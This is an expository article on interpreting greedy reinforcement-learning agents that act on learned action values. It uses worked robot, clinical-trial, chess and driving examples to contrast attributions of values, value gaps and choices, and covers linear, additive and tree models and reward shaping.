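# Interpreting Greedy Policies Built on Learned Action Values

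## How a value-based agent chooses an action, and what explaining it means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In many of its algorithms, known as value-based, the agent estimates the reward that will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Interpreting such an agent means explaining its choices in terms a person can check, most often by tracing them to the inputs the agent received, such as a sensor reading or a patch of pixels. How far this tracing can go depends on how the agent stores its values, since a person can read every value directly from a table but not from a neural network. It also depends on what is being explained, because a good explanation of an action's value does not necessarily explain why the agent chose that action.

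### The decision process

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a single number as its reward, and arrives in a new state. For example, the state of an office-cleaning robot could consist of three input variables, called features: the battery charge, the distance to the charging dock, and whether there is dirt within reach. The robot can clean, search for dirt, or drive to the dock. Its designers might set a reward of 1 for each patch it cleans and −10 for letting its battery run flat. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain whatever matters from the past.

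The agent aims to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot cleans a patch, spends a step moving, and cleans another. The rewards 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Only the next reward would count if γ were 0, while a patch at the far end of the building would count almost as much as a nearby one if γ were close to 1. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each state. For example, the robot's policy could be to drive to the dock when its charge is below 20 per cent, and otherwise to clean whatever is in reach, or search if there is nothing to clean.

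The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. It therefore depends on what the agent does afterward. Driving to the dock, for example, gives the robot no immediate reward, and all of its value comes from the cleaning that a full battery allows later.

### Q-learning and the greedy rule

Nobody hands the robot its action values. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, estimates them from experience by correcting one estimate after every step:

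Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state, and α is a step size that sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the error, which is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one that includes one real reward.

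Suppose the robot is partway through training. Its battery is low, there is dirt within reach, and its table gives 2.0 for cleaning and 2.3 for the dock. It cleans anyway, earns 1, and arrives in a state with a low battery and no dirt within reach, where the highest entry is 3.0, for the dock. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.2, the better-informed estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7. The error is 3.7 − 2.0 = 1.7, so the table's entry for cleaning rises by 0.2 × 1.7 = 0.34, to 2.34.

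The greedy policy takes the action with the highest learned action value, so that small correction switches the robot's choice in the first state from the dock to cleaning. The value gap, Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), is the difference between the values of the chosen action a and a rival b. It was 0.3 in favour of the dock and is now 0.04 in favour of cleaning. Adding 100 to every action value for that state would not change the robot's behaviour.

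An agent that followed the greedy rule from the start would learn badly. The robot would have driven to the dock and never found out that cleaning was worth more than 2.0. When action values are stored in a table, Q-learning converges to the best achievable values, but only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Agents therefore usually learn with the ε-greedy rule, acting at random with a small probability ε and greedily otherwise. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) started ε at 1, making every action random, and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million video frames. They kept ε at 0.05 when they measured how well their finished agents played.

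The maximum in the update formula means that Q-learning estimates values for the greedy policy while the agent follows a different, more erratic one. A textbook grid world shows the difference. Each move gives a reward of −1, a fall off a cliff gives −100, and the shortest path to the goal runs along the edge. Q-learning learns the values of the edge path, but while one move in ten is random, the agent sometimes falls off. Someone who read only the learned values would miss this risk, because they are calculated as if every later move were greedy.

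Explanations usually leave out the random moves, which is reasonable because nothing in the agent's inputs determines a random draw. The greedy rule accounts for every other move, so an explanation of that rule covers all but the few random moves in a recorded game.

### The deep Q-network

A table works for the office robot if charge and distance come in a few coarse steps, but it is impractical for a video game, where the same screen hardly ever recurs. Mnih and colleagues therefore replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the state as input and outputs one action value per action. Their input was the last four frames in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The first hidden layer slides 16 small filters across the image, the next slides 32 filters across the result, and a final hidden layer of 256 units combines the outputs.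 Each output unit computes the value of one action as a weighted sum of those 256 units. There were between 4 and 18 outputs, depending on the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, prints code for a somewhat larger network with the same basic design. That network outputs six values for six actions, and the agent takes the action with the largest value, as in DQN.

The algorithm trains the network by storing past steps, drawing random batches of them, and adjusting the weights to reduce the squared error between the network's output and the same one-step estimate that Q-learning uses. Because all the outputs share the hidden layers, a single pixel will often affect every action value. If it raises them all by the same amount, the greedy action stays the same.

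During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scores. The outputs of a network trained this way therefore estimate the discounted number of future positive rewards minus negative ones, regardless of their size, rather than the future score.

The paper also contains an early attempt to interpret a DQN, a plot of its predicted value over 30 frames of the submarine game Seaquest. The value jumps when an enemy appears on the left of the screen, peaks as the agent's torpedo is about to hit, and falls back to roughly where it began once the enemy is gone. The plot reflects the agent's prospects sensibly, but it does not explain why the agent fired the torpedo instead of steering away, because it does not show the values of the other actions at that moment.

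### Agents that learn a policy directly

Other agents don't choose actions by their estimated values. *Back to Basics* (2018), a benchmark study on Atari games, contrasts a DQN, which selects the action with the largest predicted Q, with policy-gradient algorithms such as A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which optimise a policy network directly. That network outputs a preference for each action, and a softmax function turns the preferences into probabilities. Only the differences between preferences affect the probabilities, just as only the differences between action values affect the greedy choice. But a preference is not an estimate of reward, so it can't be checked against a return.

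The distinction matters because some of the best-known explanation studies used agents of the second sort. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) drew saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect an output, for agents they had trained with A3C. Those agents have one output per action for the policy (the actor) and one output that estimates the value of the state as a whole (the critic). Greydanus and colleagues mapped the actor and critic separately and found that the most salient regions for each were generally very different.

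The actor's and critic's maps do not carry over directly to a DQN, because a DQN uses the same outputs to predict return and to rank actions. The critic only predicts return and is not used to choose actions after training, while the actor only ranks actions. A map of one DQN output therefore mixes what makes the situation promising with what makes that action better than another.

### Where learned values are in use

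Live systems act on learned values, but the documented ones are seldom just a DQN with a greedy rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that production systems confine reinforcement learning to a narrow part of the decision and keep the existing controller, ranker or optimiser around it. In one case, reinforcement learning estimates the long-run values used in the weights of a matching system. The survey also cautions that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or backtests.

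Some of the clearer recent cases come from advertising. *UniVA* (2026) describes a test on 20 per cent of production traffic in Tencent's WeChat Channels from 7 to 11 March 2026. One version of the system used learned action values to guide its choice of tokens when generating recommendations. It learned those values with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, so it is a hybrid. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares deployed policies from IQL and TD3+BC, which learn action values from logged data and use them to train a policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) presents a Pinterest production system that instead learns its policy directly, on the grounds that values are hard to estimate when rewards vary so much and are distributed so unevenly across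 states.

If an agent ranks actions by a learned value and other factors, even a perfect explanation of that value leaves part of the choice unexplained.

### Three questions about one choice

Suppose the office manager asks why the robot stayed to clean with a nearly flat battery. She could mean at least three things.

She may be asking any of three questions, and a correct answer to one doesn't answer the others. She may want to know which inputs moved this choice. The dirt reading tipped it, because with a low battery and no dirt within reach, the dock has the highest value in the table. She may instead want to know what the agent expects to follow, where "expects" refers only to the learned numbers. It expects a patch of dirt now and the dock afterwards, for a discounted total of 2.34. Or she may want to know how training produced these values. The estimate for cleaning stood at 2.0 until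 the robot once tried cleaning when its greedy rule favored another action, and earned a reward.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, similarly distinguish between behaviour, outcomes and predictions, and criticise earlier work for often leaving unclear which of them it was explaining. Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, so the direction explains the behaviour. A left turn would have led to the destination by a route of equal length, so the sign had no influence on the outcome, the distance travelled. The car ignores the distance on the sign, but an onlooker would use it to predict how long the trip will take.

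A value-based agent's behaviour is its greedy choice of action, its prediction is the learned action value, and the outcome is the return it actually receives. The outcome can differ from the prediction because learned values contain errors. Behaviour and prediction are unusually easy to confuse for this kind of agent because it chooses the action with the highest predicted value.

Some methods address the question about training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Gottesman and colleagues that looks for the individual training steps whose removal would most change the estimated values. This can reveal that a value that looks reliable rests on very little data. Milani and colleagues group such methods with those that split a value by type of reward because, in their view, both explain a choice through the training process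 or the task. For the office manager, the two belong in separate categories, since a split value shows her what the robot is pursuing but not how it came to pursue it.

### One decision or a whole policy

All of the manager's questions concern a single decision. A local explanation accounts for one choice in one state, and a global explanation describes the whole policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, adds an intermediate category for explanations of a particular sequence of steps, such as the moves that led up to a collision.

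Local explanations do not simply add up to a global one. The robot's battery reading may have no effect on its action at 90 per cent charge but determine the action at 15 per cent. Averaging over all states would make the battery seem moderately important, which is wrong in both cases. Some global methods therefore select states instead of averaging over them. Milani and colleagues describe a method by Amir and Amir that summarises a policy by showing stretches of behaviour from states where the best and worst actions differ most in value. Other researchers train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent and that people read in its place, or build the policy in a readable form from the start. Saulières calls policies built in a readable form intrinsically interpretable, and explanations produced after training post hoc.

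### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. An explanation can easily be convincing without being faithful. For example, "There was dirt, so it cleaned" sounds plausible for any cleaning robot, including one whose network doesn't use the dirt sensor and makes the robot clean whenever the dock is far away.

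Some systems are designed to produce explanations of this sort. Milani and colleagues discuss work in which people wrote reasons for an agent's actions and a program learned to generate similar ones. The program's output resembles what a person would have said in the agent's place, but it is not based on the agent's computation. Milani and colleagues warn that such rationalisations may increase people's trust in an agent without giving them good reason to trust it.

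If the action values are stored in a table, anyone can check the claim about the dirt sensor by looking up two rows. Checking it for a network takes an experiment, such as changing the input mentioned in the explanation and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

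## Exact tracing in tables, linear models and additive models

A table of action values has one entry per state and action, and no separate entries for battery, distance or dirt. The figures below give the value of cleaning minus the value of driving to the dock in four of the office robot's states, which differ only in battery charge and dirt. The 0.04 comes from the update worked through earlier, and the other three are made up.

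| | No dirt within reach | Dirt within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Low battery | −1.1 | 0.04 |
| High battery | −0.2 | 1.5 |

The gap rises by 2.6 from the top left of the table to the bottom right, but the battery's share of that rise depends on which feature changes first. If the battery changes first, it adds 0.9 and the dirt then adds 1.7. If the dirt changes first, it adds 1.14 and the battery then adds 1.46. Both calculations use the table correctly. They differ because the effect of dirt depends on the battery level, and a table doesn't limit how much one feature's effect can vary with another.

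A table can still answer narrower questions exactly. Comparing two rows that differ in only one feature shows what that feature changes when the others are held fixed, which would probably satisfy the office manager. But six features with ten levels each make a million states, so there are many such pairs, and no single entry gives the battery's overall effect.

### Linear action values

A linear model removes the ambiguity by giving every feature a fixed weight for each action:

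Q(s,a) = c_a + Σ w_{a,i} x_i

Here x_i is the reading of feature i, w_{a,i} is its weight for action a, and c_a is a constant for that action. Subtracting the same expression for a rival action b gives the value gap:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = (c_a − c_b) + Σ (w_{a,i} − w_{b,i}) x_i

Each feature appears in exactly one term, so its share of the gap is its reading multiplied by the difference between its two weights. The order in which the features change no longer matters, because no term depends on more than one feature.

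Take a warehouse robot that can deliver a parcel now or recharge first. It receives its battery charge b, the distance to the destination d and the value of the parcel v, all on scales from 0 to 1. Suppose it has learned these action values:

Q(deliver) = 4 + 5b − 3d + 2v

Q(recharge) = 6 + b − d + 2v

With b = 0.9, d = 0.5 and v = 1, the terms are as follows.

| Term | Q(deliver) | Q(recharge) | Value gap |
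|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Battery | 4.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Distance | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Parcel value | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 9.0 | 8.4 | 0.6 |

The robot delivers, by a margin of 0.6. Parcel value contributes 2.0 to Q(deliver), a larger effect than distance's −1.5, so it helps explain why delivering is worth 9.0. But it doesn't explain why the robot delivers instead of recharging, because it adds the same 2.0 to Q(recharge), presumably since the robot can still deliver the parcel after recharging.

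The gap simplifies to −2 + 4b − 2d. It is zero where b = 0.5 + 0.5d, so at this distance the choice switches to recharging when the charge falls below 0.75. At the present charge, it switches when the distance exceeds 0.8. The parcel's value does not affect either threshold.

The weights are a poor guide to importance because they depend on the units. If the battery sensor reported a percentage, the battery weight in the gap would be 0.04 instead of 4, but the battery's share would still be 3.6. A robot with more than two actions has a separate gap for each rival action, and a feature that cancels out in one gap may be decisive in another.

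### Choosing a baseline

The shares in the table compare the robot's situation with a reference input, called the baseline, in which every reading is zero: a flat battery, no distance to travel and a worthless parcel. This is an odd baseline, and the model doesn't require it. With another baseline x′, feature i's share of the change in the gap is (w_{a,i} − w_{b,i})(x_i − x′_i).

Suppose the robot recharged earlier at b = 0.5, with the same distance and parcel value, and a supervisor wants to know what has changed. The gap was then −2 + 2 − 1 = −1.0. It has since risen by 1.6 to 0.6, entirely because of the battery. Compared with a full battery, though, the same reading of 0.9 makes delivering less favorable. The gap at b = 1 would be 1.0, so the battery's contribution is −0.4.

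Both shares are exact, but they are measured against different baselines, so a report that "battery contributed 1.6" is incomplete unless it names the baseline. The threshold of 0.75 does not depend on the baseline, so it is safer to report if the supervisor only wants to know when the robot will switch actions.

### Treatment rules learned from clinical trials

Medical statisticians use readable action values of this kind to derive treatment rules from trial data. A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of rules, one for each treatment decision, that take the patient's history as input. The history is the state, the treatment is the action, and the patient's final outcome is the reward. *Modified interactive Q-learning for attenuating the impact of model misspecification* describes linear regression as the common choice for the action values because it makes them easier to fit and interpret.

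The calculation runs backwards from the last decision. The analyst fits a regression that predicts the final outcome from a patient's history and last treatment, then uses it to find the best last treatment for each patient. The outcome predicted under that treatment becomes the target for a regression at the previous decision. No agent explores during this process, since the trial's random assignment of treatments replaces the random moves that the office robot makes.

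Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, write each action value in a form that separates the choice from the prediction:

Q(H,A) = A · C(H) + m(H)

H is the patient's history, and A is 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. The term m(H) is the same for both actions, so it cancels. The value gap between treating and not treating therefore equals C(H), which Wang and Tom call the contrast function.

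Their worked example uses 500 simulated people, with two treatment decisions and one measurement before each, L1 and L2. Higher outcomes are better. The fitted contrast at the second decision is 479.88 − 1.54 × L2, so the rule is to treat if L2 is below 312. The rest of the fitted model includes L1, the first treatment and their product. Like parcel value in the warehouse, these change the predicted outcome but not the choice. One simulated person with an L2 of 330.79 received the treatment, but the rule would have withheld it because the contrast for that person is about −30.

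*Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression?* (Wu, Laber and colleagues, 2015) is a real application that reanalyses a randomised part of STEP-BD, a large American study of bipolar disorder. All 365 patients were to take a mood stabiliser. Of these, 85 also received the antidepressant bupropion, 93 the antidepressant paroxetine, and 187 a placebo. After six weeks, patients who had not responded to the placebo were randomly assigned to one of the two antidepressants, and most of those who had not responded to an antidepressant received a higher dose. The outcome was a depression score from 0 to 22. Lower scores are better, so the rule chooses the treatment with the lowest action value instead of the highest.

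Wu and colleagues fitted linear action values at both stages. Their candidate features included age, employment, side effects, earlier symptom scores and the patient's clinical state before the depressive episode. The resulting regime gave some evidence that patients who had a manic or hypomanic episode just before the depression may do better without an added antidepressant. The main attraction of a readable model is that a doctor can understand such a rule and object to it.

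The evidence for it is much weaker than its clarity suggests. The study lost information on 104 patients after six weeks, and only 78 had a recorded non-response at that point. Wu and colleagues filled in missing data statistically and used a stepwise procedure to select features. They present the result as a hypothesis for further trials, which seems right.

Linear models also have a mathematical problem when decisions are made in sequence. Suppose the true action values at the last decision are linear. To calculate the values at the decision before it, we assume that the doctor will later treat only if the contrast is positive, and we average over the possible later measurements. Wang and Tom show that this makes the earlier action value a highly nonlinear function of the patient's history, so a linear model may fit it badly. Q-learning for robots has the same problem, since its update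 also takes a maximum over later actions. Tracing a linear choice is exact with respect to the learned values, but those values can be systematically wrong.

### Additive models

An additive model relaxes the straight lines without mixing the features. It replaces each product of weight and reading with a curve:

Q(s,a) = c_a + Σ f_{a,i}(x_i)

The value gap is again a sum with one term per feature, and feature i's term is f_{a,i}(x_i) − f_{b,i}(x_i). One can therefore explain the choice between two actions by plotting one difference curve per feature. In the warehouse robot's linear model, the battery's difference curve is a straight line with a slope of 4. In an additive model, it could rise steeply up to half charge and then level off if extra charge stopped mattering beyond that point.

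*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes several ways to build the curves. Early additive models used smooth splines, and later ones used small decision trees. Neural additive models use a separate neural network for each feature. They are still easy to plot because each network receives only one input.

The height of a curve has no meaning by itself because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, adding any constant to one feature's curve and subtracting it from another's leaves every prediction unchanged. A common remedy is to centre each curve so that it averages zero over the data. Comparing two points on the same curve also removes the constant, so shares measured from a stated baseline are unaffected.

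Some effects depend on two features jointly. A low battery might matter only on long trips, and no sum of separate curves can represent that. Modellers can add a surface for a pair of features, and the gap then contains a term for the pair. That term is also exact, but as with the office robot's table, there is no single correct way to divide it between the two features. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 36 for nine features to 4,950 for a hundred.

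*Nonparametric Additive Value Functions* (Emedom-Nnamdi, Smith and colleagues, 2023) applied a model of this kind to 67 patients recovering from spine surgery. Smartphones recorded the patients' movements, and the patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 each day. The first 60 days after surgery yielded 1,409 daily transitions. The action was whether a patient took more or fewer steps than their median before the operation, and the reward was the negative of the pain score. The discount factor was 0.5, so pain beyond the next few days had little weight.

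Their model gives one chosen feature a curve for each action and adds a surface for each pairing of that feature with another. They fitted separate models with age, days since surgery, time at home and distance travelled as the chosen feature. In the model of the patients' actual behaviour, the curve for walking more lay above the curve for walking less across the full range of all four features. The gap was widest in the days just after surgery, which fits the usual medical advice to get patients moving early.

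The age curves illustrate the difference between explaining a value and explaining a choice. Under either action, predicted results were better for younger and older patients than for those in middle age. This pattern describes the patients' prospects but gives no reason to prefer either action. For pairs of features, Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues plotted the difference between the two actions' surfaces, which is relevant to the choice. After they improved the policy by repeatedly taking the action with the highest estimated value, the advantage of walking more was greatest among younger patients.

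These curves accurately describe the fitted model, but they are weak evidence about recovery. The patients chose how much to walk, and those in less pain probably walked more, which could produce the same gap even if walking had no benefit. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues suspect that an upturn for people who travelled more than 150 km in a day reflects a few patients with little pain. They also caution against treating any of the results as significant, because the method does not yet measure uncertainty.

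The fitting procedure penalises large components to drop unimportant features, and it pulls the curves towards zero where data are sparse. A plotted curve near zero can therefore mean either that the feature has no effect or that hardly any patients had readings in that range. Readers need to see the distribution of the data alongside the curve to tell which.

Accuracy may suffer too. In simulations with an additive reward, Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues' method beat several neural networks, including a DQN, when the feature that explained most of the reward had the leading role. When either of two other features had that role, the method did about as well as the networks on 100 episodes of data and worse on 1,000.

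### Trees that store action values

A decision tree divides the states by a series of tests, such as whether the battery is below 0.75. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf. If each leaf stores one value per action, the tree works like a table whose rows cover whole regions of states. The tests on the path identify the robot's region, and the values in the leaf determine its action. Saulières lists ten works that learn a decision-tree policy directly. Other works train a tree as a surrogate for a network.

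The path is exact, but it contains no numerical shares and may include tests that made no difference to the action. For example, parcel value raises both of the warehouse robot's action values, so a tree that has to predict those values accurately must split on it, even though the robot will take the same action on both sides of the split. Someone reading the path might reasonably conclude that parcel value affected the action.

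*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) avoids many such splits by splitting a leaf only when the best candidate split has an expected gain above a threshold. The tree starts as a single leaf and updates its action values by ordinary Q-learning. Each leaf also keeps trial values for the two halves that every candidate split would create. To estimate a split's gain, the algorithm compares the best action value in each half with the leaf's current value for the action just taken, and weights the result by how often the agent visits those states. The threshold falls slowly while the tree stays the same and returns to its starting level after each split.

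Under this criterion, a split on parcel value should gain almost nothing. The best value goes up for valuable parcels and down for less valuable ones, and the two changes cancel in the weighted sum. A split on battery can produce a gain because the robot can then deliver in one half and recharge in the other.

Roth and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated world where a robot must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. They compared it with the Pyeatt method, which splits a leaf when its history of value changes seems to come from two distributions. The results are averages over ten trials, and rewards closer to zero are better.

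| Method | Tree size | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt method | 194.2 | −75.73 |
| Conservative Q-improvement, tuned for reward | 20.2 | −18.59 |
| Conservative Q-improvement, tuned for size | 7 | −27.20 |

One of the ten trials tuned for size failed to learn a good policy, and the other nine averaged −18.8, almost as good as the larger trees. When Roth and colleagues forced the Pyeatt method to produce trees of about 20 nodes, its reward fell to about −103. These results come from one simulated task, and Roth and colleagues did not test their assumption that people find smaller trees easier to understand. Still, the result suggests that much of a large value tree can be irrelevant to the agent's choices. However, a leaf in the smaller tree averages over states with quite different expected returns, so its values estimate the return less accurately.

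Trees also represent trade-offs between features poorly. Milani and colleagues note that ordinary decision trees can only divide the states parallel to the axes, because each test uses one feature. The warehouse robot's boundary, b = 0.5 + 0.5d, slopes. A small tree that delivers only when b is at least 0.75 and d is at most 0.5 would recharge at b = 0.9 and d = 0.7, where the linear model delivers. More splits would approximate the slope with a staircase, but the tree would be harder to read than the equation.

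### Where exact shares stop being informative

**Correlated features** are the most serious problem, because they can make exact shares arbitrary. Suppose the warehouse robot also records the energy u it has used since its last charge, and u = 1 − b in all its training data. The gap −2 + 4b − 2d then equals 2b − 2u − 2d in every training example, so the data cannot be used to choose between the two formulas. The first formula assigns the gap's whole rise of 1.6 from its value at half charge to the battery, while the second assigns 0.8 to the battery and 0.8 to energy use.

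The two versions give different gaps once the relationship breaks. An ageing battery might read 0.7 after the robot has used only 0.1 of its rated energy. At the same distance of 0.5, the first version gives a gap of −0.2 and the robot recharges, while the second gives 0.2 and it delivers. The shares correctly describe whichever version the robot has learned, but they don't show that this version fits the warehouse better than the other.

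Zhang and colleagues show this with additive models on artificial data. The target depended directly on three features, and a fourth feature almost entirely determined one of them. A model with the three correct features had an average test error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with the fourth raised the error only to 0.539, so two quite different explanations fitted almost equally well. Penalising correlation between the curves helps only in part. In another of their examples, the penalty made the curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly.

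They say a single stable model may be enough to automate decisions, but they advise anyone who wants to learn about the data to look at a range of models that fit about equally well. The same distinction applies to an agent, whose own weights are the right ones for explaining what it did, even if another set would have fitted the data just as well.

**Engineered features** can make an exact explanation useless. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, distinguish between policies that are linear in the state and policies that are linear in features calculated from it. The second kind may perform better but is hard to interpret when the features are complex transformations of the state. The last layer of a DQN is an extreme case. The value gap divides exactly among the 256 hidden units that feed the layer, but knowing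 that unit 83 contributed 0.4 explains very little without knowing what unit 83 responds to.

A linear model with **many features** can be hard to read even if each feature has a clear meaning. Akrour and colleagues doubt that linear policies remain readable in high dimensions, especially when few of the weights are zero. A linear model of the Atari screens described earlier would have 28,224 exact shares for every decision, most of them for single pixels. Forcing most weights to zero shortens the list, but when features are correlated, the choice of which ones keep nonzero weights can be arbitrary. Akrour and colleagues instead keep a neural network for the values and restrict only the policy to a readable form, because they argue that a policy is usually simpler than the values behind it. For example, the warehouse robot's values depend on three features, but its choice depends on only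 two.

No division of the gap can show **where the weights came from**. The battery's weight of 4 might reflect a heavy penalty for running flat, a few unlucky trips early in training, or a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. All of these would produce the same shares and the same threshold of 0.75. To tell them apart, the supervisor would have to look at the reward function and the training data.

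## Explaining a value, a gap between values, or a choice

An attribution can divide up the action value Q(s,a), the value gap Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), or the choice itself, a function that equals 1 if the agent takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. All three depend on the same inputs, but their attributions may have nothing in common. For example, parcel value contributes equally to both of the warehouse robot's action values, so it cancels in the gap between them. It therefore belongs in an explanation of either action value but not of the gap.

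Take a self-driving car that can brake, keep going or move to the left lane. One feature, o, measures how far an obstacle blocks the lane ahead, and another, l, measures how far traffic fills the left lane, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the car has learned these action values:

Q(brake) = 5

Q(keep going) = 8 − 10o

Q(move left) = 7 − 6l

When the lane ahead is blocked and the left lane is full, o and l are both 1 and the values are 5, −2 and 1, so the car brakes. An attribution of Q(brake) assigns zero to both features, because braking is worth 5 whether or not either lane is clear. But the choice to brake depends on both features, because the car would keep going if the lane ahead were clear and would move over if only the left lane were clear.

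### Changing the values without changing the behaviour

The mismatch is a general one. Let c be any positive constant and f any function of the state, and define a new set of action values:

Q′(s,a) = c · Q(s,a) + f(s)

The gap between any two actions is then

Q′(s,a) − Q′(s,b) = c · [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]

because f(s) is the same for both actions and cancels. Since c is positive, the new gap has the same sign as the old one. An action therefore has the highest value under Q′ exactly when it has the highest value under Q, including ties, and the greedy policy is the same.

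Adding a constant such as 100 to every action value also leaves most attributions unchanged, since it raises the value at the baseline by the same amount. The function f can change them because it can vary with the features. Many methods attribute a sum by adding up the attributions of its parts. With such a method, a feature's share of Q′(s,a) is c times its share of Q(s,a), plus its share of f(s), where f can be any function of the state. For example, subtracting 5b from both of the warehouse robot's action values would remove the battery from Q(deliver) without affecting its share of the gap.

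So two agents can behave identically in every state and have completely different attributions of Q(s,a). Their attributions of the value gap differ only by the factor c, which doesn't change the proportions between features, and their attributions of the choice are the same. A correct attribution of Q(s,a) can therefore include influences that don't affect what the agent does.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which the engine Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move by roughly the same amount. Saliency maps that score a piece by how much its removal changes the value of the move, or of the position, therefore highlight White's queen. Removing the white knight that makes the tactic work, however, lowers the value of the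 bishop move far more than the values of the other moves.

### Reward shaping

Designers regularly make changes of this kind through reward shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards during training so that it can start learning before it happens to reach the goal. Carelessly chosen bonuses can lead to unwanted behavior. For example, if an agent in a corridor gets a bonus for each step towards the exit and no penalty for stepping back, a large enough bonus will make it walk back and forth forever.

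Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds this reward for every move from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

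To see why it works, add up the extra rewards along a path that starts in state s₀:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The positive part of each bracket cancels the negative part of the next. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. This total depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does, so every action value in a state shifts by the same amount:

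Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Suppose reaching the exit of the corridor gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, and the designer sets the potential to the negative of the number of steps to the exit. The table compares two fully trained agents, one with shaping and one without.

| Steps to the exit | Value of stepping towards it, unshaped | Value of stepping towards it, shaped | Gap over stepping back, both agents |
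|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 11.3 | 1.39 |

Both agents walk straight to the exit. Relative to a baseline of one step from the exit, being three steps away lowers the first agent's value by 1.9 and raises the second's by 0.1. Someone who looked only at the second attribution might conclude that distance from the exit hardly affects that agent's choices.

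The shift is also present while the agents are still learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learning agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry in its table. If they have the same experiences, they make identical corrections at every step, so their tables always differ by Φ(s). They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided these depend only on the differences between action values. Wiewiora notes that this condition holds for almost all policies in reinforcement learning, including greedy and ε-greedy ones. His proof is for tables, and two neural networks might come to behave differently because each correction to a network also affects its values in other states.

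In the extreme case, the potential equals the best achievable value of each state. The best action then has a value of zero in every state, so an attribution of that value gives every feature zero even though the agent acts perfectly. A designer would have to solve the task before choosing this potential, but some tasks have the same property without any shaping. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so every position has an expected return of zero and no square gets any credit for the predicted return, even when the agent must block the opponent's line or lose.

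### Why the choice is hard to attribute directly

Behaviour can be explained by attributing the choice itself, which is unaffected by shaping and reward units and doesn't require naming a rival action. However, the choice function takes only two values. It equals 1 when the car brakes, which happens whenever o is above 0.3 and l is above one third, and 0 otherwise. Its gradient, the rate at which it changes as a feature changes, is therefore zero on both sides of the boundary and undefined on the boundary. As a result, a gradient-based method will assign zero importance to every feature in almost every state.

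Larger changes to the input work better, but the result depends on their size. Lowering o from 1 to 0 flips the choice, while lowering it to 0.5 does not. Changing one feature at a time can still miss the cause. Suppose the car had two obstacle sensors and a reading from either was enough to make it brake. When both detect an obstacle, the car still brakes if either one is switched off, so each sensor appears irrelevant.

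The choice also doesn't show how close the decision was. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) gives an example from financial trading. Whether to buy an asset usually makes little difference to profit, but it matters a great deal at the few moments when the price moves sharply. The choice function equals 1 in both situations, whereas the value gap is small in the first and large in the second.

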